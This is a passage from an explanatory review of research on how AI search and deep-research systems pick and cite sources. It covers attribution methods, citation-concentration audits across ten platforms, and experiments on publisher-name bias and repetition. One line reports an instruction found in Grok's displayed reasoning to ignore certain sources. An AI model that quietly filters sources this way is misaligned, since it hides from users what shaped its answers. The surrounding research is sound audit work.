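score of a source = Σ over heads (learned weight × attention to that source)

The method learns the weights from real removals, using 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. It can then score the sources of a new answer without removing anything.

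To test the scores, the researchers then deleted the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the original sentence fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did about as well as methods that make many removals for every answer, and better than gradients or a plain average of attention.

This is much better evidence of reliance than agreement about support. But the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. Like ContextCite, AT2 also can't detect a page that influenced only the search. One method compared in *Citation Failure* (2025) instead keeps the attention heads that give relevant documents the highest scores, so it could favour relevant documents over those the model actually used.

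What a model already knows complicates even tests that work by removing passages. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on cybersecurity texts and compared each with its original version, using four attribution methods, most of them based on removal. The ranking of passages changed considerably after training. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

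Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer can score low if the model already knows its content. But if reliance means that the claim would have been different without the passage, a low score may be correct, because the model could have made the same claim from memory. The investigator can't remove that memory along with the passage.

### Reading the source from hidden states

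Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's hidden states whether an answer came from memory or from a passage it was given. They deleted a name from the passage if the model already knew it and left it in otherwise, so that only one source was available for each answer. The best probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the passage.

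All of the memory examples involved names the model had learned in training and none of the page examples did, so the probe might have learned to detect familiar names. That explanation is less likely because the probe also beat an earlier one on questions where the text contradicted something the model had learned. Neither test shows what the probe would detect when the page and the model's memory agree, which is the hard case for a citation.

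Yu and colleagues studied passages that a model had probably seen in training. They compared the model's activations with and without each passage, and could often distinguish older Wikipedia passages from ones written after a cutoff date. Their measure scored between 0.71 and 0.95 across nine models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They caution that this doesn't identify the source of any single answer, since a model can have learned a passage in training and still take its answer from the page.

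### From one fact to a long report

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to a research report. Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and the researchers used signals from the models' attention heads and MLPs to predict which citations were unsupported. The larger model's reports averaged about 1,091 tokens, much shorter than a typical deep-research report. The best detector for that model flagged 69% of its unsupported citations, but only about a third of all the citations the detector flagged were unsupported.

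This detector, too, was built to find unsupported citations and doesn't measure reliance. Correct citations tended to come with stronger contributions from the MLPs, the parts of the model associated with memory, which complicates the idea that page and memory compete. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory was confirming what the model had read.

When a model writes a report from notes, its activations can lead back to a note but not to the page the note came from. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses a similar problem in conversations between users and agents. It traces a passage to an earlier turn, then repeats the process from that turn until it reaches material from outside the model. Single-step attribution lost these intermediate links. If a separate agent adds the citations, as in Anthropic's system, that agent's activations could help explain how it matched a page to a sentence.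 Finding out where the sentence came from would require the writing model's activations.

Van Dort and Heuss's main experiment is even further from a deep-research report. It tested one small model adding one citation marker after one fact, with a single document to cite. A model writing a long report has to choose among dozens of sources, often for sentences that combine several of them. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on those models. An outsider could run a finished report through an open model and examine that model's attention, but this would show how the open model reads the report, and the closed model may have used different sources to write it.

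## Counting citations across many answers to find systematic source selection

Outsiders can't record what happens inside ChatGPT or Gemini, but they can ask these systems hundreds of questions and count the sites cited in the answers. The counts can show that a system repeatedly cites certain sites, for instance if it cites one newspaper five times as often as competing systems do on the same questions. They don't show which page a particular sentence came from.

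A citation pattern is evidence of systematic source selection if it holds across many questions and remains after accounting for what users asked and which pages the system could reach. The selection may happen at any stage, from the first search to when the system adds citations.

### Why one report is not enough

Suppose a system with no leaning towards a certain newspaper would cite it in 10% of its reports. If the report on the four-day week cites the newspaper, that is weak evidence of a leaning, since one report in ten would cite it anyway. If 6 of 30 reports cite it, that is double the expected rate, but chance alone would produce at least that many citing reports about one time in fourteen. If 60 of 300 reports cite it, the rate is still 20%, but the probability of at least that many by chance is less than one in a million.

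This calculation treats each report as a separate draw, so the auditor should count how many reports cite a site, not how many citations it gets. A report that relies on one long article may cite it a dozen times, and those citations all follow from one decision to use the article. The questions should also differ, because 300 runs of the four-day-week question would only show what the system cites about the four-day week. If an auditor looks through a thousand sites, a few will seem over-cited by chance, so a surprising site needs a second test on new questions.

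The 10% is hard to establish because nobody knows how often a neutral system would cite a given newspaper. Auditors instead compare the counts with something they can measure, such as citations from other AI systems or results from an ordinary search engine. Much of the disagreement about what the counts mean concerns whether that comparison is fair.

### Four measures of a pattern

Take a system that makes 20 citations to five sites, which receive 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them.

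The top-20 share is the percentage of all citations that go to the 20 most-cited sites. With only five sites, a top-2 share can measure the same kind of concentration. The two most-cited sites have 14 of the 20 citations, or 70%.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes every cited site into account. It is 0 if all sites receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single site receives almost all of them. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calculates it as

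G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × U² × x̄)

where U is the number of cited sites, xᵢ is the number of citations to site i, and x̄ is the average per site. In the example, the differences over all pairs (each counted in both directions) add up to 80, so G = 80 / (2 × 25 × 4) = 0.40.

The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two systems' top-20 lists share eight sites, they contain 32 different sites altogether, and the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25.

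A ratio to a baseline compares a site's share of one system's citations with its share of other systems' citations. If a site receives 12% of one system's citations and 3% of the others', the ratio is 4.

The first two measures both describe concentration, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the system in the example also cites five new sites once each. The top-2 share falls from 70% to 56%, because the top two sites now have 14 of 25 citations. The Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.46, because more sites now have hardly any citations.

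### Ten platforms and 120 questions

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison between platforms. In March 2026, the researchers put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms, six Chinese and four mainly serving English speakers.

 

The questions were split evenly among four categories (products, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion), and about half were in Chinese. Liu and colleagues asked each question once per platform, in a fresh conversation, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 different sites.

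| Platform | Citations | Different sites | Sites with Chinese titles | Top-20 share, technical | Top-20 share, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 1,451 | 265 | 94% | 85.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 782 | 247 | 96% | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 1,745 | 554 | 59% | 50.9% | 69.0% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1,213 | 581 | 76% | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi | 829 | 547 | 37% | 41.0% | 25.6% |
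| DeepSeek | 970 | 652 | 46% | 28.1% | 26.3% |
| Google AI | 1,248 | 663 | 25% | 49.8% | 25.7% |
| Grok | 6,264 | 2,325 | 25% | 41.9% | 27.2% |
| Perplexity | 1,197 | 647 | 50% | 38.7% | 27.7% |
| ChatGPT | 1,512 | 854 | 24% | 36.2% | 33.7% |

Over all 120 questions, the top-20 share ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu, received 20.0% of Wenxin's citations, the most of any site. The most-cited site on Doubao was Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, with 13.6%, and on ChatGPT it was Wikipedia, with 3.2%.

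The shares within one category tend to be higher than the overall shares, partly because each category has fewer citations. Qwen made only 138 citations on technical questions, so 20 sites would have had at least 14% of them even if Qwen had never cited a site twice, though 14% is still far below 81.2%.

The platforms mostly favoured different sites. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists shared about seven sites (an overlap score of 0.201). Google AI and Grok overlapped most, sharing eight of their top ten. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. DeepSeek's top 20 sites averaged only about ten citations each, so a few more or fewer could move a site on or off the list, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the questions to see how much each platform's own list changes.

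A frequently cited site isn't necessarily an authoritative one. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites.

### Sites with the same owner

Baidu-owned sites made up 24.4% of Wenxin's citations. Liu and colleagues report that this is 13.7 times those sites' share on the other platforms, which implies a share of about 1.8% there. ByteDance-owned sites made up 25.9% of Doubao's citations (13.5 times their share on the other platforms), and Tencent-owned sites made up 14.2% of Yuanbao's (6.3 times).

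These ratios are weaker evidence that the companies favour their own sites than they appear, because the baseline includes Grok, ChatGPT and other platforms that mostly cite English pages and would seldom cite a Chinese site whoever owned it. Qwen is a better comparison for Wenxin, because it belongs to a competitor, answered the same questions and also cites almost entirely Chinese pages. Qwen's most-cited site was Baidu, with 10.1% of its citations. Measured against Qwen, Wenxin's ratio is at most 2.4.

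Even that difference comes from one site, Baijiahao, which accounts for 20.0 of Wenxin's 24.4 percentage points and was not cited by any of the other nine platforms. The remaining Baidu sites received about 4.4% of Wenxin's citations, less than half the share Baidu received from Qwen. Wenxin may rank Baijiahao highly because Baidu owns it, or the other platforms may be unable to search it, and the counts fit both explanations.

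Google allows a cleaner comparison because its ordinary search results can serve as the baseline. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google Search, AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its search results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com more often than Google Search returned them for the same queries. Gemini also favoured YouTube, but by a smaller margin. Google's ownership of both sites may not fully explain this, since YouTube was also the most-cited site on Perplexity, which Google doesn't own.

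### Articles the researchers published themselves

Counting existing citations can't show whether a platform favours a site itself or cites it often because its articles are better. Liu and colleagues therefore published harmless articles, mostly about invented subjects, with distinctive phrases and numbers that they could recognise in an answer. They later deleted the articles and informed all ten companies.

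The most informative test used five pairs of articles about little-known places. The two articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing, but one went on a site that AI platforms often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. If the site made no difference, that would happen about one time in 32. In one case, 40 articles on the rarely cited site received no citations within a week.

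This makes it unlikely that better content explains the whole pattern, but it doesn't show that the language model is biased toward those sites, because the platform's search engine may visit them more often and find new pages sooner. Liu and colleagues also caution that they didn't test every combination of subject and site.

Other articles tested whether new pages get cited at all. Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about an invented concept within seven days. Across three subjects that week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated one of the distinctive details. After Perplexity first cited an article about the invented concept, it cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers and repeated the details in none. Some citations may therefore go to pages that contributed little to the text, although an answer can also use a page without repeating its distinctive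 details.

Doubao kept citing the deleted articles for the remaining four days of the test, presumably from stored copies. A count of citations therefore partly reflects what a platform's index held some days earlier.

### Is AI search more concentrated than ordinary search?

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. They ran 55,936 queries, mostly based on trending topics in the United States, through six AI search engines and two traditional ones, Google and Bing. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index than either Google or Bing. Of the sites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI search and 38% in both AI and traditional search.

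The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues found that citations are concentrated, but they didn't measure an ordinary search engine, so their results don't show whether citations are more concentrated than Google results. The second study also didn't include Wenxin, Qwen or Doubao, which had some of the highest shares in the first.

The evidence for a difference from ordinary search is also weaker than "all six" suggests. Only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both Google and Bing. ChatGPT differed from Google alone, with a p-value of 0.026, which is weak evidence across twelve comparisons. For Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, chance could easily explain the differences.

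Gemini and Grok also cited few sources. Grok gave none in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search. The Gini index tends to fall when there are fewer citations to count. A sample so small that no site appears twice has an index of exactly 0, however the system selects sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts contributed to the result for Gemini and Grok. A fairer test would draw the same number of citations at random from each engine before calculating the index.

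The choice of measure also matters. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from LMArena conversations between March and May 2025. The table covers only the roughly 9% that went to news sites.

| Provider | Different news sites cited | Top-20 share | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models were the most concentrated by both measures, and Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations. Whether Google or Perplexity was more concentrated depends on the measure. Perplexity cited many more sites only once or twice, which raised its Gini index, just as the five extra sites did in the earlier example.

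Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found a similar long tail when they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of all sites appeared only once. The Gini index was between 0.492 and 0.648 for the individual engines and 0.68 for all four together. The combined index is higher than any single engine's, which is another reason to compare indexes only between samples of similar size.

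AI tools may concentrate news access on fewer brands than older ways of finding news. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (Nielsen, 2026) compares AI tools' references to news brands with British data from 2017 on how people reached news online. Nielsen measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each brand's share, so that three brands with 50%, 30% and 20% score 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The AI tools scored far higher than any other form of access. Nielsen warns that the comparison isn't like for like, since the older data mostly tracked real users and the AI data came from prompts written for the purpose.

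### Rival explanations of a pattern

A skewed count can arise without any preference on the model's part. Each of the usual explanations calls for a different comparison.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The same system answering the same questions twice |
| The mix of questions | Different systems on identical questions, one topic at a time |
| The search index | The pages a system retrieved against the pages it cited |
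| Language | Systems that mostly cite pages in the same language |
| Blocked crawlers | Sites that admit a company's crawler against similar sites that don't |
| Licensing deals | The same site before and after a deal |
| Quality | The same text on different sites |

Grossman and colleagues repeated 100 of the queries under the same conditions and found that the average overlap in sources was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The overlap between different systems was only 0.11 to 0.18, so chance can't explain the differences between systems. Small changes of wording, such as writing "what's" for "what is", also noticeably changed the sources in AI Overviews, so a careful audit would phrase each question in several ways.

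Liu and colleagues gave every platform the same questions, so the questions can't explain why the platforms differed. The questions could still have concentrated the citations overall, since thirty questions about products will lead any system to shopping sites, but citations were also concentrated within each of the four categories.

Users chose the questions in Yang's data, so he adjusted for each question's topic and purpose, the user's country and several other factors. After the adjustment, providers still differed slightly in the political leaning and quality of the news sites they cited. The adjustment was necessary because the share of low-quality news citations was almost 10 percentage points higher for users in India than for users in the United States, a larger difference than any between providers.

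Agreement between studies with different questions also helps show that source selection is systematic. Yang found that OpenAI's models favoured Reuters and the Associated Press. Zhang and colleagues, using trending topics from a few months later, found that ChatGPT cited those two agencies more prominently than Google or Bing did.

A site that dominates the search results will probably dominate the citations too, so its share of citations should be compared with its share of retrieved pages. If a newspaper supplies 8% of the pages a system retrieves and 24% of those it cites, it gained its advantage after the search. If both figures are 24%, the search produced the pattern. Search rank should also be held constant. Zhang and colleagues found that when a site cited by an AI engine also appeared in ordinary search results, it most often ranked first in them.

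These audits counted only the sources shown to users, so their data don't allow this comparison. Overlap with an ordinary search page is a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relies on Bing, yet its answers included about 12% of the sites on Google's first page and only 4% of those on Bing's. Copilot also overlapped more with Google (18%) than with Bing (8%), although Microsoft owns both Copilot and Bing. Logs like those Amani and colleagues collected could allow a better comparison because they list the search results as well as the citations.

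**Language.** Wenxin and ChatGPT would cite different sites most often even if they chose sources in the same way, because Wenxin mostly cites Chinese pages and ChatGPT mostly cites English ones. This can matter a lot, as the comparison with Qwen reduces Wenxin's apparent preference for Baidu from 13.7 times to at most 2.4 times.

**Blocked crawlers.** Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell a company's crawler not to access their site. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that governs whether Gemini may use a site. The publishers' own choice almost certainly explains why Gemini never cited them.

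The result for AI Overviews is harder to explain. They may use a site whether or not it blocks the crawler, but they were also less likely than Google Search to cite sites that do, even after Grossman and colleagues adjusted for popularity and subject. These sites may differ in some other way, such as having more pages behind a paywall. Tracking sites that start or stop blocking the crawler would help settle this.

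A similar gap appears between companies. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that, on questions about current news, Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the restrictions, so the low figures may reflect compliance with its wishes rather than the models' assessment of its reporting.

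*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists licensing agreements between OpenAI and several publishers, including *Time*, *Le Monde*, News Corp and Prisa Media, which owns *El País*. In Yang's data, *Time*, *El País* and *Le Monde* were among the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most, but none was in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. That fits the idea that licensing deals lead to more citations.

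Other cases don't fit this pattern. *Time* also had a deal with Perplexity. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), didn't bring the *Wall Street Journal* into OpenAI's top 20. The same paper lists a deal that pays Reddit about $60 million a year from Google. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google AI in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it was also first on Grok, which Google's deal can't explain.

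A change in a deal would be a better test. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a July 2026 CNBC report that Reddit was reconsidering the benefits of its arrangement with Google. If the arrangement ends, an auditor could compare how often answers to the same questions cite Reddit before and after. Tracking citations to another heavily cited forum would help account for other changes during that period.

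A system that chose the best source every time would also cite some sites far more than others. Reuters may lead OpenAI's list because it reports a lot of news accurately. About four fifths of all the news citations in Yang's data had quality ratings, and 96.2% of the rated citations from OpenAI's models went to high-quality sites.

Some differences between systems, however, don't look like attempts to find better sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos classified 27.8% of Copilot's cited sources as AI-generated, compared with 7.3% of ChatGPT's on the same questions. Their automatic detector missed about three in ten articles from sites known for AI-generated text, so the real figures may be higher. AI-generated text isn't always bad, but a gap that large suggests the two systems filter their sources differently.

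Quality labels also need checking. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe a strong reliance on official sources because government sites received 33% of the citations among the top 25 sites. About two fifths of those citations went to PubMed Central, an archive run by a US government agency but made up of journal articles.

The paired articles come closest to separating the effect of an article's quality from the effect of the site that published it, but there are only five pairs. Experiments that change the publisher's name and keep the text the same can test more directly how the name affects the model's choice of sources.

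### Counts for deep-research modes

All these audits cover ordinary AI search, where an answer usually cites two to fifteen pages, so their percentages may not carry over to deep research. A deep-research system runs many more searches, so it may draw on more lesser-known sites, or it may return to the same few sites at each step, which would make its citations more concentrated. Where a separate agent adds the citations, that agent may introduce a separate bias toward certain sources.

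Most existing figures for deep-research modes don't measure systematic source selection. The DeepTRACE audit counted how many sources each report listed. Rao and colleagues checked thousands of URLs from Gemini's and OpenAI's deep-research reports for dead links. Both systems had answered the same 100 research questions, so anyone with the URLs could also calculate top-20 shares and how much the two systems' sources overlap.

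Auditors would need repeat runs to interpret the overlap, because Pykälä and Kaski found that even reports on the same prompt shared almost no web addresses. Counts by site should be steadier than counts by address, since two reports can cite different pages of the same newspaper, but auditors would have to measure how much steadier.

If each report contained about 79 addresses, as in that test, 300 reports would contain more citations than Liu and colleagues collected from all ten platforms. But they would cover only 300 separate questions, and producing them would take 25 to 150 hours at the speed OpenAI quotes.

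Where the system provides a log, the pages it retrieved and opened would be worth counting too. A system that takes its conclusions from content farms and then cites academic papers would do well in any citation count. An instruction to ignore certain sources, like the one users found in Grok's displayed reasoning, might appear in a citation count as a few missing sites, which a blocked crawler could also cause.

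## Experiments on why some sources are favoured

A page can drop out of a report at four points. The search may not return it, the agent may not open it, the model may not use it, or the report may not cite it. A system that favours a newspaper at any one of these points will cite it more often, but the citation count alone won't show at which point the system favoured it.

Suppose two newspapers have each published 625 relevant articles. Articles from the first newspaper pass each stage 40% of the time, so the system retrieves 250, opens 100, uses 40 and cites 16. Articles from the second newspaper do twice as well at a single stage:

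| Stage that favours the second newspaper | Retrieved | Opened | Used | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Opening | 250 | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Use | 250 | 100 | 80 | 32 |
| Citation | 250 | 100 | 40 | 32 |

The second newspaper has 32 citations in every row. In the first row, the search engine produced the difference, so the language model may have no preference. In the last row, the second newspaper influenced the report no more than the other one did. Real runs are less orderly because agents also cite pages they never opened.

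Some preferences clearly come from the search. Ai2 Asta, a research assistant for scientific literature, searches through Semantic Scholar, a database that emphasises title matches and highly cited, recent papers. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined its answers to ten queries and found what it calls an excessive presence of multidisciplinary journals and the arXiv repository. Limited access to papers can have a similar effect. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a deep-research system that can read only open-access papers, which are free to everyone. The paper cites a 2025 study by Lau and Golder in which AI tools with this limit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches. Such a system would cite mostly free papers even if its model had no preference for them.

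### A statistical model of the stages

In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) tried to separate the stages statistically. His company, Aiso Boost, monitors how often AI answers mention particular brands. He divides the process into *match* (how well a page fits the question), *exposure* (whether the system brings up evidence for the brand), *selection* (whether the answer then mentions the brand) and *prior* (the tendency to mention the brand without any visible evidence).

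The data were 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to questions that didn't name the brand. For each company's models, Tannenbaum fitted

log-odds of a mention = α + β*H* + γ*E* + δ*F* + adjustments for the type of question

*H* is the log-odds of a mention based on earlier answers to the same question. *E* is 1 if the brand's own website appears in the answer's source list, and *F* is 1 if the model used the brand's name in a search query. He then tested the predictions on later answers. Each score below is the chance that the formula ranks a random answer with a mention above a random answer without one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

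| Information used | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers only | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| Current sources, queries and question type | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| Both | 0.963 | 0.942 |

The formula predicts mentions very well, but it doesn't separate the stages well because the best single predictor, earlier answers, reflects every stage. A brand that the search engine returns every week will have a long history of mentions, even if the model has no memory of it.

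Exposure has a similar problem. GPT models mentioned the brand in 2.8% of answers with neither signal and in 49.0% of those where only its website was listed. But the source list doesn't distinguish pages the system retrieved from pages it opened or cited. The website may also be on the list because the answer mentions the brand.

Tannenbaum measured how well pages matched a question for only one company, using 199 questions. The match barely predicted whether the company's website was listed. It scored 0.545 for GPT, which could be due to chance, and 0.641 for Gemini. He calls the fitted equation predictive, not causal. Finding the stage where a preference enters requires an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

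### Same text, different publisher

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested whether a source's name affects models' preferences by changing only the name attached to a text. They gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different publishers, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. If names made no difference, every publisher would win about half its comparisons. The larger models had clear preferences and mostly agreed on them, while the smallest had weak ones.

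The wording of the question probably contributed to this. When two stories have the same content, the publishers' names are the only evidence of their standards, and a person would probably rely on the names too.

In a second experiment, the model chose among three real articles for each of 3,855 news events. The articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Khan and colleagues then swapped the outlets' names. The model chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so some of its apparent political preference was a preference for certain outlet names.

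When the researchers told them not to favour any source, the models' choices changed little, and some models chose left-leaning and centrist stories even more often.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran their own web searches. It used twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, and 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scholarly papers. An agent saw up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address, and chose which ones to show the user. The agent couldn't open any pages, so the experiment tests only the choice among search results.

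To allow for differences in quality, Song and colleagues used a separate model to check which of the user's requirements each result met, with the result's source hidden. They then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. A site's preference score is how many percentage points more often agents select its results than those of an average site.

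In searches for papers, arXiv scored between +16 and +34 depending on the model, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, between +16 and +47. Reddit scored between −21 and −38. Agents also passed over better results. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which the better result met one more requirement than the worse one and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time.

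The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name, because the researchers identified the favoured sites from the same runs, and some of those sites' results may have had merits that the list of requirements missed. Swapping the addresses while keeping the text fixed avoids this problem. The table shows how many percentage points more often five of the models chose an item when it had a favoured address than when it had a disfavoured one.

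| Model | Products | Hotels | Scholarly papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (not significant) | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

For GPT-5.6-Luna, the 14.1 points mean that it chose a paper about 57% of the time when the paper had the favoured address and 43% when it had the other. All twelve models showed a significant effect for papers. The models had to choose between two results that met the same requirements, so the address could matter more than it would if one result were clearly better.

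Song and colleagues also tested instructions on five models that were choosing products. Telling the model that a web address has no relation to price changed its choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling it that the disfavoured shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. The first instruction dealt only with price, so the models may still have favoured a shop for other reasons. But both studies suggest that telling a model to disregard a source has little effect.

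Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, rewarding them for choosing the better one, and labelled the products with invented shop names. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the trained models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. When each name was on the better product equally often, no preference developed. The same balanced training almost removed the models' existing preference for Amazon. The experiment doesn't show how the commercial models acquired their preferences.

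### When sources disagree

Research often turns up pages that contradict each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts with invented facts and sources, so the models couldn't rely on anything they already knew. Each of 13 open models saw two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth. One table might come from a government registry and the other from a social media user. The measure is the change when the sources are named:

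source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If a model gives the registry's answer a probability of 50% without names and 70% with them, the preference is 20 percentage points. Overall, the models ranked governments above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

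The researchers then repeated the weaker source, showing the social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once. All the models now preferred the social media user's answer, with an average shift of 30 points. When the two tables were attributed to different users, the shift was 34 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's answer. The number of times the text appeared mattered much more than the number of users named as its source.

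A simple calculation shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a government registry is right 90% of the time, a social media user is right 60% of the time, and one of their two answers must be correct. The odds in favour of the registry are

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 to 1

A second copy of the user's post adds no information, so the odds should stay at 6 to 1 in favour of the registry. If a second user reached the same answer independently, the odds should fall to 4 to 1.

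Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence the answer. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. For one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference for more credible sources.

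The models had to answer from short tables without writing out any reasoning, whereas a research agent could look for further evidence. But the traces of commercial deep-research systems also suggested that these systems use repeated information more often.

### Highly cited, recent and free papers

For scholarly writing, *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the works that models cite with those that human authors cite in the same places. The researchers removed each sentence containing a citation from 1,746 language-technology conference papers and asked six models to write a replacement citing the same number of works.

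The models favoured well-known work, especially when a citation supported a claim. For those citations, the model with the largest gap chose papers that had been cited about 4.5 times as often as the authors' choices. The gap was much smaller when a citation contrasted a work with the authors' own, and two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did. But for these contrasting citations, all six models chose work that was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors' choices.

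These models were citing from memory, and many of their references were wrong or invented. Depending on the model, the researchers could match only 40 to 82% of them to a database record, compared with 87% of the authors' references, and they dropped the rest. Models are more likely to reproduce a famous paper's title correctly, so dropping unmatched references may exaggerate the preference for famous papers. The models' training also ended before the conference papers appeared, which limited how recent their references could be. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the models still favoured older work among papers old enough to have been in every model's training data.

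In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models papers to choose from, so the models did not have to recall any from memory. Each prompt showed 30 papers, chosen at random from 120 real ones on one machine-learning topic, and the model could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the publication years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

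Hiding citation counts doesn't stop models from concentrating on the same papers. The 12 most-chosen papers still received 23 to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices, and models from different companies favoured much the same papers. Moving the titles and abstracts to other records showed that the preference followed the text. For GPT-5 mini, the text accounted for about 90% of the variation in how often it chose each paper, and the displayed year for under 2%.

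Eight human experts did the same task on 53 of the prompts. Their 12 most-chosen papers received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly what random choices would give on those prompts, compared with 24.5 to 31.9% for the models. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the comparison involves very few people. It is also unclear whether the models learned which papers researchers cite or share a standard for judging abstracts. The models tended to favour papers on core methods over applied ones, which could fit either explanation.

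Showing models a citation measure affects which sources they choose. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of journals and conferences with their h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* articles from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The models consistently favoured venues with a higher index.

The evidence that AI systems favour free papers is weaker. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 77 to 92% of the confirmed references from ten models were open access, compared with roughly 50 to 55% of published literature. But that baseline covers all papers, not the papers a human author would cite on the same topics. In the study by Song and colleagues, free archives such as arXiv scored highly, but so did IEEE, a publisher that charges for many of its papers. Free sites such as Reddit and YouTube scored badly, so being free is not enough to make a source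 favoured. Free access may matter more for which papers a system can read, or which ones were in a model's training data.

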